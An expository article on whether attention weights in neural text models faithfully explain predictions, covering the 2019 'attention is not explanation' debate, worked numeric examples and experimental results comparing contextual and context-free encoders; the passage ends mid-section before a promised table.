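# Whether attention weights in transformers are meaningful outside their original context

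## Attention weights, contextual encoders and four ways of leaving the context out

Attention is a step in a neural network that turns a list of vectors into a single weighted average. The attention weights are the coefficients of that average, one non-negative number for each item in the list, and they sum to 1. Language models use attention to combine information from the words of a text. Since every word seems to get its own weight, people often read the weights as a measure of which words mattered. Whether the weights measure this depends on what the vectors contain. In most modern networks, the vector at a word's position already carries information about the rest of the sentence, and researchers disagree about whether the weight then reflects anything about the word itself. One way to find out is to remove the surrounding text and see what the weights still mean.

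### Tokens, embeddings and encoders

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer architecture, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English–German translation. Each token has a row in an embedding matrix, a table of numbers that the model learns during training. This row is the token's static word vector, and it is the same in every context, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan".

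An encoder then computes a new vector for each position. An uncontextualised model uses only the token at that position, so "bank" still has a single vector. A contextual encoder also uses the surrounding tokens. A recurrent network such as an LSTM does this by reading the text one token at a time and updating a running state. A convolutional network combines each token with its near neighbours, and a transformer lets every position use information from every other position.

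Attention over text began with a contextual encoder. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) ran one recurrent network over the source sentence from left to right and another from right to left, then joined the two states at each word. They describe the resulting vector as holding information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around that position.

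### Two attention formulas

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced what is now known as additive attention, in which a small feed-forward network scores each encoder output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, write it in a form that suits classification. With encoder outputs $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and a query vector $q$:

$$s_i = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

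The vector $v$ and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters. In a question-answering task, $q$ represents the question. Position $i$ has the attention score $s_i$, and the softmax in the middle formula turns the scores into weights. The model makes its prediction from the summary vector $c$. A classifier like this computes one distribution of weights per text, whereas the translation model of 2014 computes a new one for every word it produces.

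Suppose the scores for the three-token text "not very good" are 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Weights are usually shown as a heat-map, which would shade "good" darkest here.

Transformers use scaled dot-product self-attention, where each token has a query of its own. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

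$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a query or key vector. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so its magnitude tends to grow with $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish, so they divide the products by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

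Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ is the distribution for token $i$. The whole matrix is called an attention map, and the unit that computes it is called a head. Each head has its own three projection matrices. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers with eight heads each, so it produces 48 attention maps for one text and 48 distributions for each token. "The attention weight of a word" is well defined for the additive classifier above, but for a transformer it means little unless one specifies the layer, the head and the token that supplies the query.

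For "not very good" with $d_k = 4$, suppose the query of "good" has products 4, 0 and 2 with the three keys. Division by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the products are 2, 0, 0 for the query of "not" and 0, 0, 2 for the query of "very", the full map is:

| Query of | weight on "not" | weight on "very" | weight on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
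| "not" | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| "very" | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| "good" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

### Why a weight on a position is a weight on a mixture

The two examples can be combined into one small model, with the self-attention map as the encoder and the additive attention on top. The encoder layer uses the static word vectors as its value vectors and contains nothing else. Its output at the position of "good" is then 0.67 times the vector for "not", plus 0.09 times the vector for "very", plus 0.24 times the vector for "good" itself.

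The additive weights multiply these mixtures. The share of "not" in the summary vector is

$$0.09 \times 0.58 + 0.24 \times 0.21 + 0.67 \times 0.67 \approx 0.55,$$

while "good" ends up with 0.32 and "very" with 0.13. The heat-map gave "good" two thirds of the weight. Yet more than half of the vector behind the prediction comes from "not", which had the lowest weight of the three.

A contextual encoder computes $h_i$ as a function of all the tokens, $h_i = f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and $\alpha_i$ multiplies the result. The weight doesn't measure how much of $h_i$ came from $x_i$. In an uncontextualised model $h_i = f(x_i)$, so the weight applies to something computed from token $i$ alone. Even then, the weight is still relative to the other tokens' scores, which appear in the denominator of the softmax.

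Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the trouble in recurrent networks, where the model computes attention over hidden states that all the words may have influenced, but people display the weights over the original words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, likewise note that the items being weighted may already differ from the model's inputs in uninterpretable ways.

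Real transformers also add each layer's input back to its output and pass the result through non-linear layers, so multiplying maps together no longer gives exact shares. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) instead used gradients to estimate the mixing in BERT, a twelve-layer transformer encoder. They took the gradient of each hidden vector with respect to each input token, which measures how strongly a small change in the token would move the vector. They then expressed each token's gradient as a fraction of the total. Over 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, each token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. It usually remained the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more in about 30% of cases.

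These figures rest on a linear approximation around each input, and they don't mean that information about the original word is lost. When Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input embeddings, a nearest-neighbour search within the same sentence recovered the right token 93% of the time. So a word can be recoverable from the hidden vector at its position even when most of what shapes that vector comes from elsewhere. This is enough to justify labelling the position with the word, but it's a much weaker basis for saying that an attention weight on the position measures the word's contribution.

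### What would count as an explanation

People who show attention heat-maps usually mean them to explain a prediction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to keep the two standards apart. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give that judge. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

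Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some input. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

Attention heat-maps are one of several methods of feature attribution, which score how much each input token mattered to an output. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a token, and leave-one-out methods delete the token and record how far the output moves. Heat-maps of every kind rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out this assumption without endorsing it. The phrase "not very good" is hard to reconcile with independence, because the effect of "good" depends on "not".

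Two measures of distance recur in the experiments. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(y, y') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |y_k - y'_k|$$

If a model's output moves from 90% positive and 10% negative to 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average $m = (\alpha + \alpha')/2$:

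$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however long the text is. Reversing the weights 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 to 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 gives a divergence of about 0.25. Jain and Wallace use total variation distance for predictions and Jensen-Shannon divergence for attention weights. Serrano and Smith use Jensen-Shannon divergence for predictions instead, so the divergence figures in the two papers measure different things.

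### The dispute of 2019

Researchers have read attention weights as explanations for about as long as attention has existed. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted theirs as alignments between English and French words, and Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of self-attention. In February 2019, Jain and Wallace objected that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and that very different weights often produced almost the same prediction. Serrano and Smith, working independently, concluded that the weights are a noisy guide to importance. In August, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second explanation does not make the first one false, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on which kind of explanation one wants.

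These first experiments used recurrent networks, mostly bidirectional, and a few simpler encoders for comparison. They examined a single layer of attention in each model, whereas a transformer has a stack of attention maps. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the literature that grew out of the exchange, still counted studies of multi-head attention among the rarer contributions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the matter as still contested and the earlier work as largely a study of encoder models in classification tasks.

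### Four meanings of "outside the original context"

Several of these papers remove the context, but they don't all remove the same thing, so a result about one kind of removal may not apply to another.

**Training without a contextual encoder.** Researchers can train a model from scratch with attention on top of representations $h_i$ that each depend on token $i$ alone. Jain and Wallace use a variant that passes each embedding through one linear layer and a simple non-linearity, and Serrano and Smith use one with no encoder at all. This tests whether attention weights track the importance of tokens when $h_i$ cannot mix information from different tokens. If they do in this model but not in its contextual counterpart, that suggests the problem lies in the encoder rather than in attention itself. However, the two networks are trained separately, and the one without context may have learned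 to solve the task differently.

**Moving the weights into another model.** The experimenter takes the weights computed by a contextual model and imposes them on a second model that processes every token in isolation. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this with the weights of an LSTM. Only the second model lacks context, since the weights come from a network that read the whole text. The experiment tests whether the weights contain information about tokens that a different model can use. If they do, they are more than a by-product of one network's parameters. This would not establish that the original network relied on those tokens for its own prediction, so the experiment bears only indirectly on faithfulness.

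**Giving the model a context-free input.** This method keeps the trained model unchanged and replaces the text with a single token, random tokens, or one token repeated. The aim is to find out how much of an attention pattern comes from the parameters and positions, and would appear whatever the text said. A single token leaves only one position to attend to, so the softmax gives $e^{s}/e^{s} = 1$ for any score $s$. The weight is therefore 1 for every word in the vocabulary and carries no information. Serrano and Smith exclude texts that leave only one item for the final attention layer, for the related reason that one item allows only one ranking. Many transformers add markers at the start and end of each input, which give a lone word other positions to attend to, but the weights then also depend on the markers. Few or no inputs of any of these kinds appear in training, so the model's behaviour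 on them may not be typical of its behaviour on sentences.

**Computing scores for bare token pairs.** It's also possible to skip running the model. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ with static word vectors $e_a$ and $e_b$, the matrices of a first-layer head fix a score:

$$s(a, b) = \frac{(e_a W^Q)(e_b W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This formula gives the affinity between two tokens that the parameters encode before the model receives any text. With the original transformer's 37,000-token vocabulary, each head has about 1.4 billion such ordered pairs. The formula leaves out position, which Vaswani and colleagues add to the embeddings before the first layer. It is at best exact only for that layer, because later layers receive mixtures instead of individual word vectors. It also gives a score rather than a weight, because the softmax computes each weight from the scores of all the tokens present. A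 score of 2 becomes a weight of 0.67 when two other tokens score 0 and 1, but only 0.33 when both also score 2.

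## Attention in models trained with and without a contextual encoder

If the problem with attention weights is that they multiply vectors that already mix information from several tokens, one remedy is to train a model without that mixing. Two 2019 papers did this. Each put the same attention layer on top of several encoders, including an uncontextualised one for comparison, and checked how well the weights tracked importance. Neither paper made this comparison its main experiment, but in both the uncontextualised models behaved very differently from the recurrent ones.

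### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace trained models on twelve datasets. Seven are for two-way classification: film review sentiment (SST for single sentences, IMDB for whole reviews), whether tweets mention adverse drug reactions, baseball or hockey posts, world or business news, and two datasets of hospital discharge summaries, each for a different diagnosis. Four are for question answering, one using CNN news articles and three using synthetic stories from bAbI, where the answer depends on one, two or three sentences. The last, SNLI, is for classifying whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

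Their main encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which they compare with an uncontextualised variant they call the "average" encoder. The name is a little misleading because this model also has attention, which determines the weights in the average.

For each test text, they ranked the tokens by attention weight and by another importance score, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.69 means they agree on about 85%. The table gives mean values of τ. For tasks with fixed classes, these are the means for the class coded 0.

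| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, average encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Baseball/hockey | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| World/business news | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
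| bAbI, two sentences | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The average encoder comes out ahead on every dataset, but part of its lead in the gradient columns follows from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed while varying the input. For a binary classifier $\hat y = \sigma(\theta^\top \sum_j \alpha_j h_j)$, where $\sigma$ squashes the score into a probability, this gives

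$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_i} = \hat y(1-\hat y)\sum_j \alpha_j\, \theta^\top \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Without a contextual encoder, $h_j$ depends on $x_i$ only when $j = i$, so the sum has only one term and the gradient is $\alpha_i$ times a factor for the token. Some correlation between the gradient and $\alpha_i$ is therefore almost guaranteed. In the BiLSTM, all the terms remain, so $\alpha_i$ is only one of many weights that affect the gradient for token $i$.

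Leave-one-out scores don't have this complication, because the model runs again without the token and computes new weights. Here too the average encoder had the higher correlations, by about 0.375 on average. For a classifier without context one can work out why. If $c$ is the summary vector and $c'$ the summary after deleting token $i$, then

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(c - h_i).$$

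The effect of deleting a word grows with its attention weight, but it also depends on how far the word's vector $h_i$ lies from the rest of the text. No such formula holds for the BiLSTM, where deleting one word changes the vectors at all the other positions.

Kendall's τ is an imperfect measure here because it counts every pair of words equally, so disagreement about many irrelevant words with tiny weights can outweigh agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that the same noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention (except on SNLI). Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, consider τ misleading and use Pearson correlation, which gives large weights more influence. Their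 ordinary LSTM reaches a correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients on the baseball and hockey posts, where Jain and Wallace found τ values of 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. The absolute level of agreement in recurrent models therefore depends heavily on the measure. The gap between encoders is more reliable, since both were evaluated with the same measure.

### Permuted and adversarial weights

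Jain and Wallace also changed the weights of trained models directly, leaving the hidden vectors as they were. In the first test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often tiny, even for texts where one word had held most of the weight. For one negative film review, which the BiLSTM scored at 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive, shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006.

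The second test was a search for adversarial weights, meaning a distribution as far as possible from the original in Jensen-Shannon divergence that changes the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum divergence of 0.69. In the review above, the original weights highlighted "waste" and an adversarial set highlighted "was", with essentially the same prediction.

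The diabetes data were an exception. Moving the weights did change the output when the model predicted diabetes, and Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis. They also describe the average encoder's weights as doing better on these tests. The adversarial search is more contested than shuffling because the attention layer might never produce the weights it finds. Jain and Wallace admit this, and Wiegreffe and Pinter criticized them for it. Shuffling has a similar weakness, but both tests show that many BiLSTM predictions hardly depend on which positions get the weight.

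### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith used an easier test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Their four datasets have more classes: ten topics for Yahoo Answers questions, ten ratings for IMDB reviews, and five ratings for Amazon and Yelp reviews.

They trained two kinds of network on each dataset. A hierarchical network applies attention to the words of each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors. A flat network applies it once, to all the words of the document. They trained each kind with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that reaches two tokens to either side, and no encoder, for a total of 24 models. All the tests concern the final attention layer, so the items ranked in the hierarchical networks are sentences. Even without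 an encoder, a sentence vector combines the words of that sentence, so only the flat network without an encoder is fully uncontextualised.

To erase a set of items $R$, they set its weights to zero and rescaled the others so that they again sum to 1:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \sum_{i \in R}\alpha_i} \quad \text{for } j \notin R.$$

If the attention weights on "not very good" are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, erasing "good" and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 gives 0.27 and 0.73. Without rescaling, the summary vector would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training and could distort the output.

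Erasing only the top item rarely changed the predicted class. In the recurrent hierarchical models, 84% to 90% of test documents kept their class both when the top sentence went and when a random other sentence went. Serrano and Smith therefore continued down the ranking until the decision flipped, and compared four rankings:

- a random order
- attention weight
- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight
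- the product of this gradient and the weight

A good ranking should flip the decision after few removals. The attention ranking usually took fewer removals than a random order, but in models with encoders the gradient ranking did clearly better. In each of these 16 models, the gradient ranking flipped the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention did. In ten of them, it needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of all test documents. In the flat recurrent models, the decision often flipped only after a very large share of the words had been removed, under any ranking.

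With convolutional encoders, decisions flipped after far fewer removals, at least in the flat networks. Without an encoder, the share of items that had to be removed fell sharply, and ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. Ranking by the product of the two still often required the fewest removals, which makes sense because a word can have a large attention weight and a vector that favours no particular class.

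The low removal counts should be read with some caution, since random removal also flipped the encoderless models' decisions sooner, especially on Amazon. Serrano and Smith read this as a sign that these decisions are more brittle, and brittleness lowers the removal count for every ranking. The better evidence is that attention rankings no longer did worse than gradient rankings, since both were tested on the same brittle models.

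The encoderless models are also mostly weaker. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | recurrent | 74.6 | 50.3 | 56.9 | 63.0 |
| Hierarchical | convolutional | 72.8 | 48.9 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Hierarchical | none | 73.1 | 46.1 | 51.2 | 58.6 |
| Flat | recurrent | 75.5 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| Flat | convolutional | 73.1 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 60.7 |
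| Flat | none | 72.3 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 58.2 |

Dropping the recurrent encoder lowers performance by between 1.5 points (Yahoo Answers, hierarchical) and 6.4 points (Amazon, flat). Words such as "basketball" are strong evidence of a text's topic even without context, whereas the difference between four and five stars depends more on how the words combine.

In the flat model without an encoder, the query is a learned constant, so each word has the same attention score in every document. For words $a$ and $b$ with scores $s_a$ and $s_b$, the ratio of their weights is always $\alpha_a / \alpha_b = e^{s_a - s_b}$. Adding "film" with a score of 0 to "not very good" lowers the weight of "good" from 0.67 to 0.61, but "good" still gets 2.72 times the weight of "very". The weights are meaningful outside the original context because they come from a fixed list of word scores. The drawback is that "good"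 counts the same after "not" as anywhere else.

### Does a recurrent encoder spread the signal?

Serrano and Smith suggest that the late flips may occur because a recurrent encoder copies the informative part of a few words into the vectors at many other positions. Erasing the position of "terrible" then has little effect, since the encoder has already run and the neighbouring vectors contain the same information. In the flat model without an encoder, however, erasing a position is the same as deleting the word.

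Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give a way to look for this. In a classifier with a linear output layer, the final score is an attention-weighted average of scores that each position would produce alone:

$$w^\top \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big) + b = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w^\top h_i + b).$$

If spreading has made the position scores nearly equal, changing the weights can't change the prediction much. For example, if the three words have scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 and weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the probability of the positive class is 0.87, and reversing the weights raises it only to 0.89. With scores of −3, 0 and 4, the same reversal lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.16.

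Trained BiLSTMs often resemble the first case. In news texts that the model classified correctly, a single position's vector alone would have given the correct class an average probability of 0.89. The average was 0.71 on SST and 0.57 on the anaemia records, so the amount of spreading varies considerably across tasks.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues measured the mixing from the input side in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). They used gradients to estimate how much each input token influences a given hidden vector, and expressed the spread as a normalised entropy, which is 0 if one token has all the influence and 1 if all tokens have equal influence. BiLSTMs scored 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on newsgroup posts and 0.93 on SST. In all their models, attention correlated notably more strongly with the importance of hidden vectors than with the importance of the input tokens at the same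 positions. One would expect this if the weights carry information about positions and the encoder breaks the link between positions and words.

Testing a proposed cause should also involve changing it and checking whether the effect changes. Mohankumar and colleagues first measured how similar the hidden vectors are, using conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all of them. In ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 task settings, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. When all the vectors lie in a narrow cone, any weighted average of them does too, so different attention weights give similar summaries.

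They then built two LSTMs with less similar states. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds conicity to the training loss, which reduced conicity by 71% to 93%. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the ordinary LSTM, though the Diversity LSTM's accuracy on the CNN dataset was 58.2%, compared with 63.1% for the ordinary LSTM. Both versions changed their decisions after fewer removals in several datasets, and shuffling their attention weights changed the output much more than it did in the ordinary LSTM.

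Vectors can be dissimilar without each one representing its own word. An encoder that moved each word's information one place to the right would pass both of these tests and still produce a misleading heat-map. Mohankumar and colleagues offer some evidence about the words themselves. They trained a second network to pick out a short set of words from which the classifier could still make its prediction, and measured the share of attention those words received. On SST, the share rose from 35% in the ordinary LSTM to 62% in the Diversity LSTM, while the selected words shrank from 24% to 17.5% of the text. The Amazon result is less convincing because the share rose only from 35% to 40% while the selected words grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the attention per selected word fell.

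Tutek and Šnajder intervened directly on the link between each hidden vector and its word. Their "tying" method adds a penalty to the training loss for the squared distance between the vector and the word's embedding. They then replaced the trained attention weights with uniform or shuffled ones. The table shows F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) with additive attention, and the points lost when the weights were shuffled. The last column comes from a preliminary run with a deeper, untied network.

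| Dataset | F1, ordinary BiLSTM | loss when shuffled | F1, tied | loss when shuffled | loss, ordinary with three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 0.7 |
| World/business news | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 0.1 |
| Baseball/hockey | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 1.4 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | – |

Tying lowers F1 by about a point and makes the model far more dependent on where the attention weights fall. It also lowers the average single-position probability on the news data from 0.89 to 0.62, so most positions no longer encode the prediction for the whole text.

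Adding a word's embedding to its hidden vector, without any penalty, preserves as much information about the word as tying does. On SST, it raised the estimated mutual information between embeddings and hidden vectors from 2.3 to 5.1, compared with 4.9 for tying. But it barely changed the average single-position probability, which fell from 0.71 to 0.69, while tying lowered it to 0.59. So the vector at a word's position has to contain little signal from the rest of the sentence, as well as information about the word itself.

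These experiments make the spreading account likely for recurrent classifiers, though sensitivity to shuffling proves only that the weights affect the output, not that the most heavily weighted word caused the decision. Tutek and Šnajder treat fragility as a point in favour of interpretability because it leaves fewer alternative explanations, and they say their methods are not foolproof. The last column gives reason for caution about deeper models, because with three layers the ordinary model became almost insensitive to its attention weights, although they call these results far from conclusive.

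### A rival account: attention as a gate

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, attribute attention's failure to explain predictions to the task rather than the encoder. When the input is a single text, the query is a fixed parameter, so the attention score is a function of $h_i$ alone. They argue that attention then works as a gate, a unit that scales a vector by a number computed from that same vector. In their notation a gate has the form $f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$, and attention fits this form if $f$ leaves $X$ unchanged, $g$ computes the scores and the softmax replaces $\sigma$. On this view, the weights of a single-text classifier don't reflect the reasons for its prediction. The argument doesn't apply to tasks with two texts or to translation, because the query is no longer fixed.

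Their experiments show a sharp difference between the two kinds of task. Training recurrent classifiers with uniform attention weights lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on SST, 0.8 on IMDB and 0.1 on news, but by 41.8 points on SNLI and 44 to 48 on the bAbI tasks. With the original weights, annotators usually judged the three most heavily weighted words relevant to the prediction for both IMDB and bAbI. After the weights were shuffled, the IMDB model still classified 84% of the sampled texts correctly, while the bAbI model was correct on 24%.

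Much of the SNLI drop comes from the model's design. The classifier receives only the weighted sum over the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the output only through the attention weights. When the weights are uniform, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other without access to the second. Its accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The weights are therefore necessary in this network, but that doesn't show that they identify the words responsible for an answer.

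The gate account also doesn't explain the difference between encoders. Its proof doesn't involve the encoder, so it applies equally to a model without one. Yet on single texts, where attention is a gate in both cases, Jain and Wallace's gradient correlations are between 0.65 and 0.81 for the average encoder and between 0.08 and 0.47 for the BiLSTM. Their BiLSTM correlations are no better on paired texts, at 0.17 to 0.30 for bAbI and 0.20 for CNN. A gate can also be informative, since a value near zero shuts a vector out. Vashishth and colleagues seem to be right that a single-text classifier often has little need for attention, which helps to explain why shuffling the weights does so little harm. But the encoder explains more of the evidence than the gate account does on the separate question of whether a weight belongs to a word.

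They make an explicit exception for self-attention. In a transformer each token supplies its own query, so the weights depend on pairs of tokens even when there is only one text, and attention doesn't reduce to a gate. To test this, they shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT, fine-tuned for classification, and of a translation transformer. Performance dropped substantially in every kind of task, including single-text classification. BERT's performance evidently depends on its attention maps more than a BiLSTM classifier's depends on its single attention layer, but shuffling the weights provides little evidence about whether any one weight measures a word's importance.

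### What a comparison of architectures leaves open

Because each network is trained separately, the attention weights of a context-free model reflect its own solution to the task, not the BiLSTM's. The two solutions may be similar when single words are enough to determine the answer. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, trained a context-free network that matched an LSTM on SST, with both reaching an F1 of 0.76 under dot-product attention. But the context-free model fails when the answer depends on how words relate. On the easiest bAbI task, which asks where a person is, the context-free network of Mohankumar and colleagues reached 42% accuracy, while their LSTM reached 99%. Jain and Wallace's average encoder also did much worse on question answering, so its high correlations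 there come from a model that often gets the answer wrong.

The tied and diversified LSTMs partly avoid this problem, since they keep a contextual encoder and most of its accuracy. But they are still newly trained models, so a user can't use a tied LSTM's attention weights to explain an existing LSTM's prediction.

The comparison did not test the attention weights inside transformers. Chrysostomou and Aletras included BERT, but only to supply vectors to an added attention layer, and they examined only that layer's weights. Serrano and Smith list multi-headed attention and self-attention among the variants that could behave differently. Transformers mix information between tokens, as recurrent encoders do, so it is reasonable to guess that they have similar problems, but this cannot be confirmed by testing classifiers with one attention layer. Later work does not always distinguish between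 these classifiers and transformers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which is about transformers that generate text, cites Jain and Wallace together with Serrano and Smith for the statement that raw attention is not always faithful to a model's decisions.

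## An LSTM's attention weights used in a model that sees no context

A context-free classifier that learns its own attention weights may have little in common with an LSTM trained on the same task, so Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from the LSTM and made a context-free network use them. This was one of four tests in their reply to Jain and Wallace. The other three examined only the LSTM, and they determined which datasets and weights this test used.

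### Two objections to the adversarial weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced by the evidence that attention correlates only weakly with other importance scores. They objected to the adversarial weights, the distributions Jain and Wallace found for individual texts that were very different from the original weights but did not change the prediction much.

Their first objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. The attention layer computes them from the hidden vectors and is trained together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation by choosing new weights directly, separately for each text. There may be no single set of parameters that would produce all of these distributions across a dataset.

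The second objection is that the existence of another explanation doesn't rule out the first. A binary classifier reduces a text to one number, and for an average IMDB review it has 179 attention weights to work with. Many combinations of weights can produce the same number, so Wiegreffe and Pinter weren't surprised that a search finds some. The model's trained attention layer still produced one particular distribution.

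Jain and Wiegreffe later reviewed their dispute in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), which includes Jain's replies from the time. He agreed that the whole attention model is the proper object of study, but asked why people then print heat-maps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention identifies the one the model used. The second reply seems right, because a faithful explanation has to give the cause the model used, and the possibility of other causes is no reason to think the weights identify it.

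### Three tests of the LSTM

All four tests use binary classification and a single-layer bidirectional LSTM with additive attention. Performance is the F1 score on the positive class, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the model needs attention by training the same network with the attention weights frozen at equal values. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on world and business news and from 0.942 to 0.934 on baseball and hockey posts, so they dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST, where F1 fell by 0.009, as a borderline case. F1 fell most on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

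This is a sensible filter, but a network trained without attention can learn to compensate, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the ordinary network doesn't use its attention weights.

The second test measures how much the weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM eight times from different random starting values and compared the attention distributions. The distributions were surprisingly stable on SST, but on Diabetes the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied a great deal between runs. This variation makes the adversarial distributions for those records less remarkable. It also makes the original heat-maps less informative about the task, since another training run would have highlighted other words.

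For the third test they trained an adversary, a complete LSTM that imitates the base model's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the base model, the loss for each text is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term grows when the two predictions differ, and the second rewards the adversary for moving its weights away from the base model's. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The adversary has one set of parameters for the whole dataset, which addresses the first objection. The table gives the best-scoring adversaries among those with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69.

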